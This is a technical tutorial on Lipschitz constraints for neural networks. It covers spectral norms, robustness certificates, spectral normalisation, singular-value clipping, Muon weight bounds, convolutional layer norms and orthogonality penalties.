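# Lipschitz and Contractive Constraints on Neural Network Weights

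## What it means for a network to be Lipschitz or contractive

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of trained weights, adds a fixed vector (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation) to every entry. Training adjusts the weights to fit the data, but ordinary training doesn't limit how much a small change in the input can change the output. An image classifier may change its answer after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. A Lipschitz constraint limits this sensitivity, usually by restricting the weight matrices, because the sensitivity of common activations is already limited.

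The name comes from the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down an early form of the inequality in 1864 while studying Fourier series, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). The constraint is best known as a protection against adversarial examples. It is also used in training some image generators, in differential privacy (where it limits how much one person's data can affect a model) and in systems that repeatedly apply a network to its own output.

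### The Lipschitz constant

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a smooth function of one variable, it is the steepest slope, which is 3 for 3x and 1 for sin x. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line because its slope grows without limit. For a smooth function with many inputs and outputs, the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) replaces the slope, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector at any point.

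A function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz, or non-expansive. ReLU, the most common activation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so its slope is 0 or 1 and its constant is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrected two constants that earlier papers had given as 1. The correct constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid function and 1/2 for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Bounds that used the old values remain valid but are looser than necessary.

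### What a matrix does to lengths

The vectors of length 1 in the plane form a circle, and a matrix turns that circle into an ellipse (possibly flattened to a line segment or a point). The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values of the matrix. In any dimension, every matrix W has perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … that it sends to perpendicular vectors of lengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. These lengths are the singular values, and the largest, σ₁, is the spectral norm, written ‖W‖.

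The spectral norm is exactly the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer x ↦ Wx + b. When two inputs differ by d, the outputs differ by Wd, because the bias cancels. Write d as c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …. By Pythagoras,

‖Wd‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + … ≤ σ₁²(c₁² + c₂² + …) = σ₁²‖d‖².

So no difference grows by more than the factor σ₁, and a difference that points along v₁ grows by precisely that factor.

An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix W whose singular values all equal 1, or equivalently one with WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is the transpose and I the identity matrix. Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations and reflections, preserve the length of every vector. Rectangular matrices whose singular values all equal 1 are called semi-orthogonal. Luo and colleagues prove that a tall one preserves all lengths, while a wide one sends some directions to zero but never stretches any vector.

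### From one layer to a whole network

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L₁ and g has L₂. Applying g after f gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ ‖x − y‖,

so constants multiply along a chain. An activation that works entry by entry with slopes between −1 and 1 cannot enlarge any coordinate of a difference, so it contributes a factor of at most 1. A network with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₙ and such activations therefore satisfies

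Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖.

Most methods for constraining weights rely on this product bound. If every matrix has spectral norm at most 1, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, regardless of the data or the length of training. Similar rules apply to networks with branches. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) shows that adding the outputs of two functions with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂ gives a function with constant at most L₁ + L₂, and concatenating them gives at most √(L₁² + L₂²).

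The bound takes little computation because power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose, can estimate each layer's spectral norm without a full decomposition. But the bound is the product of these norms, so ten layers with norm 2 allow a stretch of up to a factor of 1,024.

### Why eigenvalues are not enough

A square matrix W also has eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which some nonzero vector v, called an eigenvector, satisfies Wv = λv. Both λ and the entries of v may be complex. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. It can be far smaller than the spectral norm but never exceeds it, because W stretches an eigenvector by |λ| and stretches no vector by more than the spectral norm.

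The matrix A with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) is upper triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, both 0.5. But A sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, about 10.025 and 0.025. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, is therefore about twenty times the spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue.

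Repeated multiplication by A eventually shrinks every vector. Starting from (0, 1), the first entry runs 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, and the vector is not shorter than it started until the eighth step. A spectral radius below 1 guarantees only this eventual decay, and only when the same matrix is applied every time with nothing in between. If A alternates with its transpose, which has the same eigenvalues, each pair of steps can multiply a vector's length by 100. Spectral radii therefore can't be combined into a bound for a stack of layers the way spectral norms can. Eigenvalue bounds are best suited to recurrent networks, which reuse one matrix at every time step, though even there the activation between steps invalidates the simple linear argument.

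### Non-expansive and contractive maps

A contractive map has a Lipschitz constant strictly below 1. The strict inequality matters when a map is applied repeatedly to its own output. A quarter turn of the plane is 1-Lipschitz, but repeating it keeps every point except the centre circling forever. The shift x ↦ x + 1 is also 1-Lipschitz, and it has no fixed point, meaning no p with f(p) = p.

The Banach fixed-point theorem excludes both kinds of behaviour. Let f map the space of n-dimensional vectors into itself with Lipschitz constant L < 1. Then f has exactly one fixed point, and the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)), … converges to it from every starting point x. To see why, note that each step is at most L times as long as the one before. The step lengths are therefore bounded by a geometric series with a finite sum, so the sequence converges. Because f is continuous, the limit is a fixed point.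 If p and q are both fixed points, then ‖p − q‖ = ‖f(p) − f(q)‖ ≤ L‖p − q‖, and since L < 1, p must equal q.

The argument also shows that after k steps, the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most Lᵏ/(1 − L) times the length of the first step. If the first step has length 1, getting within 0.01 takes at most 8 steps for L = 0.5 and at most 66 for L = 0.9. The guarantee requires a single L below 1 that works for every pair of points. The function √(1 + x²) brings any two points closer together, but its slope approaches 1 as x grows, so no such L exists, and the function has no fixed point.

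Brau and colleagues describe simulated audio circuits in which Massi and colleagues replaced the nonlinear components with learned blocks. The simulator solves the circuit by iteration, and convergence depends on the combined map being a contraction. A network with bounded layers satisfies this condition by construction, but an unconstrained network may not.

Whether a map is contractive depends on how distance is measured. The matrix A above is far from contractive in Euclidean length, but its Lipschitz constant is only about 0.64 when vectors are measured by √(x₁² + 1600x₂²). Banach's theorem also applies with this measure, so repeated use of A converges. However, 0.64 does not bound how much A can stretch a perturbation in Euclidean length.

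Strict contraction is mostly a drawback in a deep classifier, because the bounds on the layers multiply. If each of fifty layers has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, the constant of the whole network is at most about 0.005, so its output hardly changes with its input. Designers of classifiers therefore usually aim for a constant of exactly 1 in each layer.

### The robustness certificate

A classifier produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin M is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If the function that produces the scores has Lipschitz constant at most L, then M and L give a distance within which no change to the input can change the predicted class.

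Let a perturbation δ change the scores by a vector Δ. Then ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. For the winning class y to lose to a rival j, the difference between their two scores has to fall by at least M. That fall is at most |Δ_y| + |Δ_j|, and for a fixed total length of Δ this sum is largest when the winner drops and the rival rises by the same amount, which gives √2‖Δ‖. So the fall is at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change as long as

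‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the certificate in this form. Suppose a classifier gives scores of 3.1, 1.7 and 0.4, so the margin is 1.4. With L = 1 the certified radius is 1.4/1.414, or about 0.99. With L = 10 it is 0.099, and with L = 1,000 it is below 0.001. Multiplying all the scores by ten would increase the margin and the Lipschitz constant equally and leave the radius unchanged, so a large margin alone does not show that a classifier is robust. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

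The calculation needs one ordinary run of the network. Exact verification, which searches for a damaging perturbation or proves that none exists, is far too slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. For example, a network that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable. The usual measure of success is therefore certified robust accuracy at radius ε, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. If a network classifies 7,800 of 10,000 images correctly, and 6,200 of those have a certified radius of at least ε, its certified robust accuracy is 62%. The true share of inputs classified both correctly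 and stably at that radius may be higher, because the certificate gives only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error.

### Why measuring the constant after training rarely works

Computing a trained network's exact Lipschitz constant, which would give certificates without any change to training, is intractable in general. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that the problem is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Each hidden unit in such a network is either on or off, and each on/off pattern gives a different linear map. With n hidden units there are up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the maps whose patterns actually occur. Scaman and Virmaux showed that finding it is at least as hard as maximising a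 convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extended the two-layer hardness result to every p-norm, the family of distance measures that includes the Euclidean one. For three layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

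Some of the stronger hardness results in this literature have lost their support because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The conjecture is false, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, had relied on it to rule out good polynomial-time approximations in the 1-norm and the max-norm, and Froese and colleagues had relied on it to argue that brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The NP-hardness results never depended on the conjecture.

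That leaves upper bounds. A certificate needs an upper bound, because an estimate of L that is too low would overstate the safe radius. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, identify semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, as the source of the tightest bounds computable in polynomial time, but it is practical only for fairly small fully connected networks. For large networks the product bound is arguably the most popular choice, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). It is also very loose. Scaman and Virmaux trained small ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, where a grid search comes close to the true constant:

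| Layers | Product bound | Constant found by grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

As depth increases to seven layers, the true constant barely changes while the bound grows far above it. The gap is much larger in networks of realistic size. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, with the largest Jacobian norm they found on real images. The bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it was already near 10²⁷, and at that value a margin of 10 would certify a radius below 10⁻²⁶. For the smaller ResNet18, *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a product of about 10⁵⁰.

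Khromov and Singh argue, with decent evidence, that the true sensitivity is close to their lower figure. They looked for more sensitive points by mixing the most sensitive images with one another, and the Jacobian norms did not double. But the search could have missed worse points, so the lower figure does not guarantee a limit on the network's sensitivity.

The product bound is loose mainly because the layers' stretching directions are misaligned. It is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is, after the activation, the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if two layers have diagonal weight matrices, the first with entries 10 and 0.1 and the second with 0.1 and 10, the product bound is 100. But the second layer reverses the first's scaling, so with a ReLU between them the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Scaman and Virmaux showed that in an idealised case, where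 each matrix has one dominant direction and those directions are random, the bound is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer.

Orthogonal matrices remove this source of error because they stretch all directions equally, which leaves nothing to misalign. More generally, training against the bound tends to narrow the gap between the bound and the true Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small image classifier with a loss that requires a margin in proportion to the computed bound. The bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant with ordinary training, but only 1.42 times with the new loss. The median certified radius, which they computed with a slightly sharper variant of the certificate, rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

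### Where a constraint can enter

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by the point at which the constraint acts.

The constraint can be a penalty term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows as the weight matrices depart from orthogonality, and training trades it off against accuracy. This is easy to add to existing code, but the matrices end up only near the target, and small excesses multiply across layers. If each of 50 layers finishes with a spectral norm of 1.05, the product bound is about 11.5, and every certified radius shrinks by that factor.

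The constraint can be built into the parametrisation. The optimiser then adjusts unconstrained parameters θ, and a fixed formula turns them into a weight matrix that meets the constraint for every value of θ. The simplest example is dividing a matrix by its spectral norm. Gradient descent runs unchanged, and the bound holds at every step, provided the program evaluates the formula accurately. However, training has to evaluate and differentiate the formula at every step. In many designs, the finished matrix can be stored after training, and the network then runs at its normal speed.

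The third place to enforce the constraint is the optimiser's update. The weights start as orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step would make them non-orthogonal, so the optimiser takes the part of the gradient tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices and then follows a path that stays in the set. The network needs no extra formula to keep its weights orthogonal, and in exact arithmetic its layers remain 1-Lipschitz throughout training.

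## Scaling and clipping the singular values of a weight matrix

Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm requires computing that norm for every layer at every training step. A singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds all the singular values and their directions, gives this norm but is slow. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) used a faster method in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two perfectly, its gradient can vanish and the generator stops learning. Miyato and colleagues limited the discriminator's Lipschitz constant to avoid this.

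### Spectral normalisation

For each layer, the program stores the weight matrix W and a vector u of length 1, which starts out random. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1. Call the result v.
2. Compute Wv and rescale it to length 1. This is the new u, which the program keeps for the next training step.
3. Take σ = uᵀWv as the estimate of the spectral norm.
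4. Run the network with W/σ in place of W, and update W by its gradient.

Steps 1 and 2 are one round of power iteration. The vector u is a combination of W's left singular vectors, and multiplying by Wᵀ and then by W multiplies its i-th component by σᵢ². The component with the largest singular value therefore grows relative to the others in every round. For a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 and a starting vector with equal components, the estimate is 2.858 after one round and 2.998 after two. Convergence is much slower when the top two singular values are close. If the ratio of the second to the first is 0.99, the second component, measured relative to the first, is still 13% of its initial size after a hundred rounds.

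A single round per training step is usually enough because the weights change little between steps, so the stored u is still nearly right. The estimate can never exceed the true norm, so any error leaves the scaled matrix with a norm above 1. Miyato and colleagues checked the norms during training and found them mostly between 1 and 1.05. Training took 10–20% longer than with weight normalisation, a simpler method, on the small images of CIFAR-10, but the difference almost disappeared on somewhat larger images.

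The gradient has to account for the division, since changing W also changes σ. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the normalised matrix W/σ, and let u₁ and v₁ be the directions belonging to the largest singular value. A small change dW changes σ by u₁ᵀ dW v₁. Applying the quotient rule to W/σ gives the gradient with respect to W:

(1/σ) (G − g·u₁v₁ᵀ), where g is the sum of the entrywise products of G and W/σ.

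Once u and v have converged, small changes in them have no first-order effect on σ, so the program can treat them as constants when it differentiates uᵀWv. The formula fails if the two largest singular values are exactly equal, but that doesn't happen in practice.

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second adjusts the top singular direction, and Miyato and colleagues interpret it as a penalty whose strength g depends on the data. The second term also makes the whole gradient perpendicular to W (the entrywise products of the two sum to zero). This is expected, since scaling W up or down doesn't change W/σ or the loss.

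Dividing by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, would take even less computation and also guarantee a spectral norm of at most 1. But an n × n matrix with equal singular values would have all of them scaled to 1/√n, and only a matrix with a single nonzero singular value would reach a spectral norm of 1. The constraint therefore favours discarding all but one direction when a layer needs to pass on a strong signal. Weight normalisation, which rescales each row to length 1, has a similar bias. Miyato and colleagues found that the singular values in the early layers of their weight-normalised discriminators were concentrated in a few directions, while spectral normalisation left them more spread out.

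### Limits and penalties

Spectral normalisation always divides, so it enlarges a matrix whose norm is below 1. A matrix with norm 0.5 doubles. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, divide only when the norm exceeds a chosen limit c. After each ordinary update, they replace W by

W / max(1, ‖W‖/c).

After each update, this method divides any weight matrix W whose norm exceeds c by enough to bring the norm down to c, and leaves other matrices unchanged. It changes the stored weights, whereas spectral normalisation leaves W unconstrained and normalises a copy. The gradient needs no correction term because the division comes after the update. If the network has d layers and nothing else in it stretches distances, its Lipschitz constant is at most c^d.

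The same rule works for other measures of distance. If distance is the sum of absolute differences, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. If distance is the largest absolute difference, the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Both norms can be computed exactly in one pass over the weights.

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) had earlier used power iteration to compute a penalty. It adds (ρ/2)‖W‖² to the loss for each layer, with a fixed coefficient ρ. The gradient of this term is ρσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so the program runs one round of power iteration to estimate σ₁, u₁ and v₁, and adds the resulting ρσuvᵀ to the ordinary gradient. This penalty shrinks W only along its top singular direction, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of all the squared singular values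 and shrinks every direction.

The penalty doesn't set a target for the norm. Training settles on a value that balances the penalty against the data loss, and that value isn't known in advance. This matters a lot for a certificate, because the norms multiply across layers. It hardly matters for improving accuracy on new data, which was Yoshida and Miyato's goal. With large batches, their penalty gave the best test accuracy on all four combinations of network and dataset they tried.

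### Clipping

Scaling shrinks every singular value because one of them is too large. Clipping replaces each singular value s by min(s, c) and leaves the directions unchanged. For a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 and a limit of 1, the two methods give:

| | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Frobenius distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Scaling | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 2.11 |
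| Clipping | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |

Scaling and clipping both produce a matrix with spectral norm 1, but scaling also cuts the middle and smallest singular values to a third of their original size, although neither was above the limit. A signal along the direction with the smallest singular value reaches the next layer at 7% of its strength instead of 20%, and it shrinks further if later layers are scaled in the same way.

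Clipping the singular values of W at c gives the nearest matrix to W, in Frobenius norm, whose spectral norm is at most c. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) takes this fact from earlier work on image processing. To prove it, write W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with the singular values as its entries. Let X be any matrix with spectral norm at most c, and let Y = UᵀXV. Multiplying by orthogonal matrices changes neither norm, so Y also has spectral norm at most c, and the Frobenius distance from W to X equals the distance from Σ to Y. No entry of a matrix can exceed its spectral norm, so each diagonal entry of Y is at most c. Where Σ has an entry s above c, the corresponding entry of Y therefore differs from it by at least s − c. Clipping changes each such entry by exactly s − c and leaves the others unchanged, so no X within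 the limit is nearer to W.

Gouk and colleagues also describe their scaled matrix as the closest one within the limit, but they measure distance by the spectral norm of the difference, and by that measure clipping gives an equally close matrix. In the example, both results are at distance 2 from the original, and no matrix within the limit can be closer, since the norm has to fall from 3 to 1. The spectral norm of the difference depends only on the largest change, so it doesn't reflect how much scaling shrinks the other directions.

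The drawback of clipping is that it requires computing an SVD. Two alternatives are to store the matrix in factored form, with its singular values as separate parameters, or to approximate the clipping.

### Capping without a decomposition

Multiplying a matrix by its transpose and then by itself again cubes its singular values. If W = UΣVᵀ, then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, because the inner orthogonal factors cancel. The same holds for every odd power. We can therefore apply an odd polynomial such as p(x) = ax + bx³ to the singular values by computing aW + bWWᵀW, which keeps the singular directions U and V and changes each singular value s to p(s), up to sign. This requires only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast. An SVD makes poor use of them and usually needs higher numerical precision.

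Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use this to approximate min(s, c) for all singular values at once. Their *spectral soft cap* applies two cubics in turn, first x − αx³ and then x + αx³, with a strength α ≥ 0. In the combined polynomial the cubic terms cancel, which leaves

x − 3α²x⁵ + 3α³x⁷ − α⁴x⁹.

Small singular values barely change because x⁵ is tiny for small x. Suppose the limit is 1 and a training step can raise a singular value by at most 0.1. The soft cap must then reduce 1.1 to 1, and the smallest α that does this is about 0.159. With this α, a singular value of 0.2 changes by about 0.00002, and one of 0.5 falls to 0.498. A singular value that stayed at 1 during the step falls to about 0.94, so the cap is somewhat stronger than necessary near the limit.

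The soft cap works only when singular values exceed the limit slightly, so it can keep a matrix under the limit but can't bring one down from far above it. With the same α, it would map a singular value of 3 to −1.64, which reverses the direction and still exceeds the limit in magnitude.

The *spectral hard cap* imitates clipping more closely. It uses the identity min(s, c) = ½(c + s − |c − s|), with the absolute value written as (c − s) times the sign of (c − s). The matrix version of the sign function sets all nonzero singular values to 1, turning UΣVᵀ into UVᵀ, and iterated odd polynomials approximate it well. However, the approximation stays fixed while the learning rate usually falls towards zero late in training, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that its errors can then accumulate. The soft cap avoids this because α shrinks along with the learning rate.

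The third map, the *spectral hammer*, finds the top singular value by power iteration and sets it to c by adding (c − σ₁)u₁v₁ᵀ to W. It leaves the other singular values unchanged, so the spectral norm can remain above c. For example, with c = 1, it changes singular values of 3, 2 and 0.2 to 1, 2 and 0.2, which leaves a spectral norm of 2. Repeated use brings the norm down if updates enlarge only one direction at a time, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

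### Why the optimiser matters

The soft cap requires a limit on how much one training step can raise a singular value, and most optimisers provide no useful one. Adam and its common variant AdamW scale each entry of the update separately, so entries are typically about the size of the learning rate η. An n × n update whose entries all equal η has spectral norm nη, or 1,000η when n = 1,000.

The recent optimiser Muon works on the matrix as a whole. It takes a running average of the gradients, uses an odd polynomial iteration to bring the singular values of that average close to 1, and multiplies the result by η. Newhouse and colleagues chose a polynomial that never overshoots 1, so the update has spectral norm at most η. By the triangle inequality, a matrix with norm at most c has norm at most c + η after the update, so the soft cap only has to map c + η back to c. They prove that a suitable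 α always exists if the matrix starts within the limit, and solving a quartic equation gives the value of α.

With Muon, even plain weight decay imposes a strict limit. Let w be the decay coefficient, so that each step first multiplies W by 1 − ηw and then adds an update of norm at most η. Then

new norm ≤ (1 − ηw) × old norm + η.

If the old norm is at most 1/w, the right-hand side is at most 1/w − η + η = 1/w. At a norm of exactly 1/w, decay removes η and the update adds at most η. So a matrix whose norm starts at or below 1/w stays there, for any data and any learning rate η with ηw ≤ 1.

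Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that if a matrix starts with a norm above the limit of 1/w, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηw. For w = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the limit is 10 and any excess halves within about 350 steps. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes another way to see the result, due to Sfyraki and Wang. Each step replaces W by a weighted average of W and a matrix of norm at most 1/w, so if W is within the limit, it stays there.

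The limit is strict but often loose. With w = 0.1 in each of ten layers, the product bound is 10¹⁰. Lowering each layer's limit to 1 takes w = 1, which is strong decay and shrinks every direction, including those far below the limit. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) points out that decay can pull the weights away from a point where the gradient is zero, even if that point satisfies the limit, whereas an explicit projection would leave it unchanged. This may matter less than it seems, because Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a suitably falling learning rate, Muon with weight decay converges to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the original loss subject to ‖W‖ ≤ 1/w. If such a point is strictly inside the limit, the gradient of the original loss there is zero.

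Newhouse and colleagues also describe a compromise that decays only the part of each singular value above a threshold β. If each step removes a fraction r of this excess, the norm moves towards β + η(1 − r)/r, where η is the learning rate. For β = 1, r = 0.1 and η = 0.02, this value is 1.18, and it approaches 1 as η falls to zero.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, the kernel, over an image. Suppose the kernel covers k × k pixels and the layer has m input channels and m output channels (a colour photograph has three channels). Each output pixel depends on mk² input numbers. Yoshida and Miyato, and later Miyato and colleagues, arranged the kernel as an m × mk² matrix R and used the norm of R.

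But R describes how one patch of the input produces one output pixel. The layer maps a whole image to a whole image, and the patches overlap, so the layer's norm can be larger than R's. For a single channel and a 3 × 3 kernel of ones, R is a row of nine ones, with norm 3. On a uniform image, ignoring the edges, every output pixel is nine times the input pixel, so the layer has norm 9. Dividing the kernel by R's norm of 3 leaves a layer that still stretches some images threefold. If the kernel instead has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, both norms are 1.

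For a kernel that moves one pixel at a time, the layer's norm lies between ‖R‖ and k‖R‖. It is at least ‖R‖ because an image can contain the single patch that R stretches most, with zeros everywhere else. It is at most k‖R‖ because each input pixel appears in at most k² patches, so the norm of all the patches together is at most k times the norm of the image. Normalising R to norm 1 can therefore leave the layer's norm anywhere from 1 to k. Over ten layers with 3 × 3 kernels, the true Lipschitz constant could be as large as 3¹⁰, or 59,049. As the two kernels above show, only the maximum ratio of the layer's norm to ‖R‖ is fixed in advance, although Miyato and colleagues remark in a footnote that the norm differs only by a predefined factor.

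Gouk and colleagues instead run power iteration on the layer itself. Multiplying by W becomes an ordinary convolution, and multiplying by Wᵀ becomes a transposed convolution, the operation that networks already use to pass gradients backwards. The vector u becomes an image-sized array. Each round takes about as much computation as sending one example forwards and backwards through the layer, and the method accounts for padding at the edges and for kernels that skip pixels. Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions*, credit Ryu and colleagues (2019) with extending spectral normalisation to convolutions.

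Power iteration finds only the largest singular value, but clipping needs all of them. Sedghi and colleagues compute them exactly with a Fourier transform, which writes an n × n image as a sum of n² waves of different frequencies. They assume that the image wraps around, so that a kernel reaching past the right edge picks up pixels from the left. Convolving a wave with the kernel then multiplies it by a complex number, the kernel's Fourier coefficient at that frequency. The waves are perpendicular, so with one channel the singular values are the absolute values of the n² coefficients. For the kernel of ones, the coefficient at frequency zero is the sum of the entries, 9, which is the norm found above.

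With m channels, each frequency has an m × m matrix, with one coefficient for each pair of input and output channels. Different frequencies don't mix, so the singular values of the layer are those of all n² matrices together, and two lines of Python can compute them. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, this replaces one 65,536 × 65,536 matrix with 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, and the decompositions take about a millionth of the work.

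Most real layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. *LEAN* (2020), a paper on removing unneeded parts of convolutional networks, calls the difference in norm negligible for large images. But the wrap-around norm can be lower than the zero-padded norm, so it isn't always a safe upper bound. For the one-dimensional kernel (1, −1) on three pixels, the norm is 1.73 with wrap-around and 1.80 with zero padding. Running the Fourier calculation for an image enlarged by k − 1 pixels in each dimension gives an upper bound for zero padding, because the extra pixels can hold the zeros. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, derives another upper bound from the structure of zero-padded convolutions.

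Sedghi and colleagues clip a convolution by clipping its singular values at each frequency and transforming back. The result is still a convolution, but its kernel may now be as large as the image. They cut it back to k × k by discarding the outer weights, which can push the norm above the limit again. Alternating the two operations would converge to a small kernel within the limit. In practice, they perform each operation just once every hundred training steps, which they say often brings the norm close to the limit.

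*Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) objects that this can't be correct, because convolutions can't have arbitrary singular values. With a single channel, for example, nearly all of them come in equal pairs. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeats the objection and adds the case of a 1 × 1 kernel with one channel, whose singular values are all equal. These examples don't quite support the conclusion, since clipping equal values leaves them equal. The real obstacle is that a k × k kernel has too few weights to match most clipped spectra, so the truncated layer has no guaranteed norm. Scaling doesn't have this problem, because a k × k kernel divided by a number is still k × k.

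Sedghi and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, and clipping at 0.5 cut the test error of a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3%. Clipping the reshaped matrix R instead gave the same best accuracy, so the choice of norm made little difference there. The exact method was also faster on a graphics processor when they clipped at every step, taking 11,004 seconds for 10,000 batches, compared with 14,490 for clipping R.

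## Penalties that pull weights towards orthogonality

Scaling and clipping put a ceiling on the singular values but do nothing to raise the small ones, so a deep network can respect every limit and still lose most of its signal on the way through. An orthogonality penalty pulls every singular value towards 1 from both sides. For each weight matrix W, it adds to the training loss the term

(b/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

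where b sets the strength and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The term is zero exactly when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. Computing it takes only matrix multiplications.

### The effect on one singular value

The gradient of the penalty is 2bW(WᵀW − I). If W = UΣVᵀ, this equals 2bU(Σ³ − Σ)Vᵀ, so a step down the gradient keeps the singular directions and moves each singular value s on its own. With learning rate η and c = 2ηb, the step changes s to

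(1 + c)s − cs³.

For small enough c, singular values above 1 fall and those between 0 and 1 rise, while a value of exactly 0 stays at 0. Near 1, each step multiplies the error by about 1 − 2c. At c = ½ that factor is 0, so convergence is very fast: 1.1 goes to 0.9845 and then to 0.9996. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) point out in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that the step with c = ½ is exactly one round of the simplest form of Björck orthogonalisation, an iterative method for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. A small c is much slower but safer. With c = ½, a singular value of 3 goes to −9, so matrices with large singular values need scaling down first.

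### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, used the penalty to make image classifiers harder to fool. (In signal processing, a matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 is an example of a Parseval tight frame.) After every ordinary training step, their program makes one penalty step,

W ← (1 + c)W − cWWᵀW,

with c = 0.0003 for the CIFAR images and 0.0001 for photographs of house numbers. In large fully connected layers, it updates only a random 30% of the rows each time. For a one-dimensional convolution, the method also divides the output by the square root of the kernel's width, which offsets the overlap between patches.

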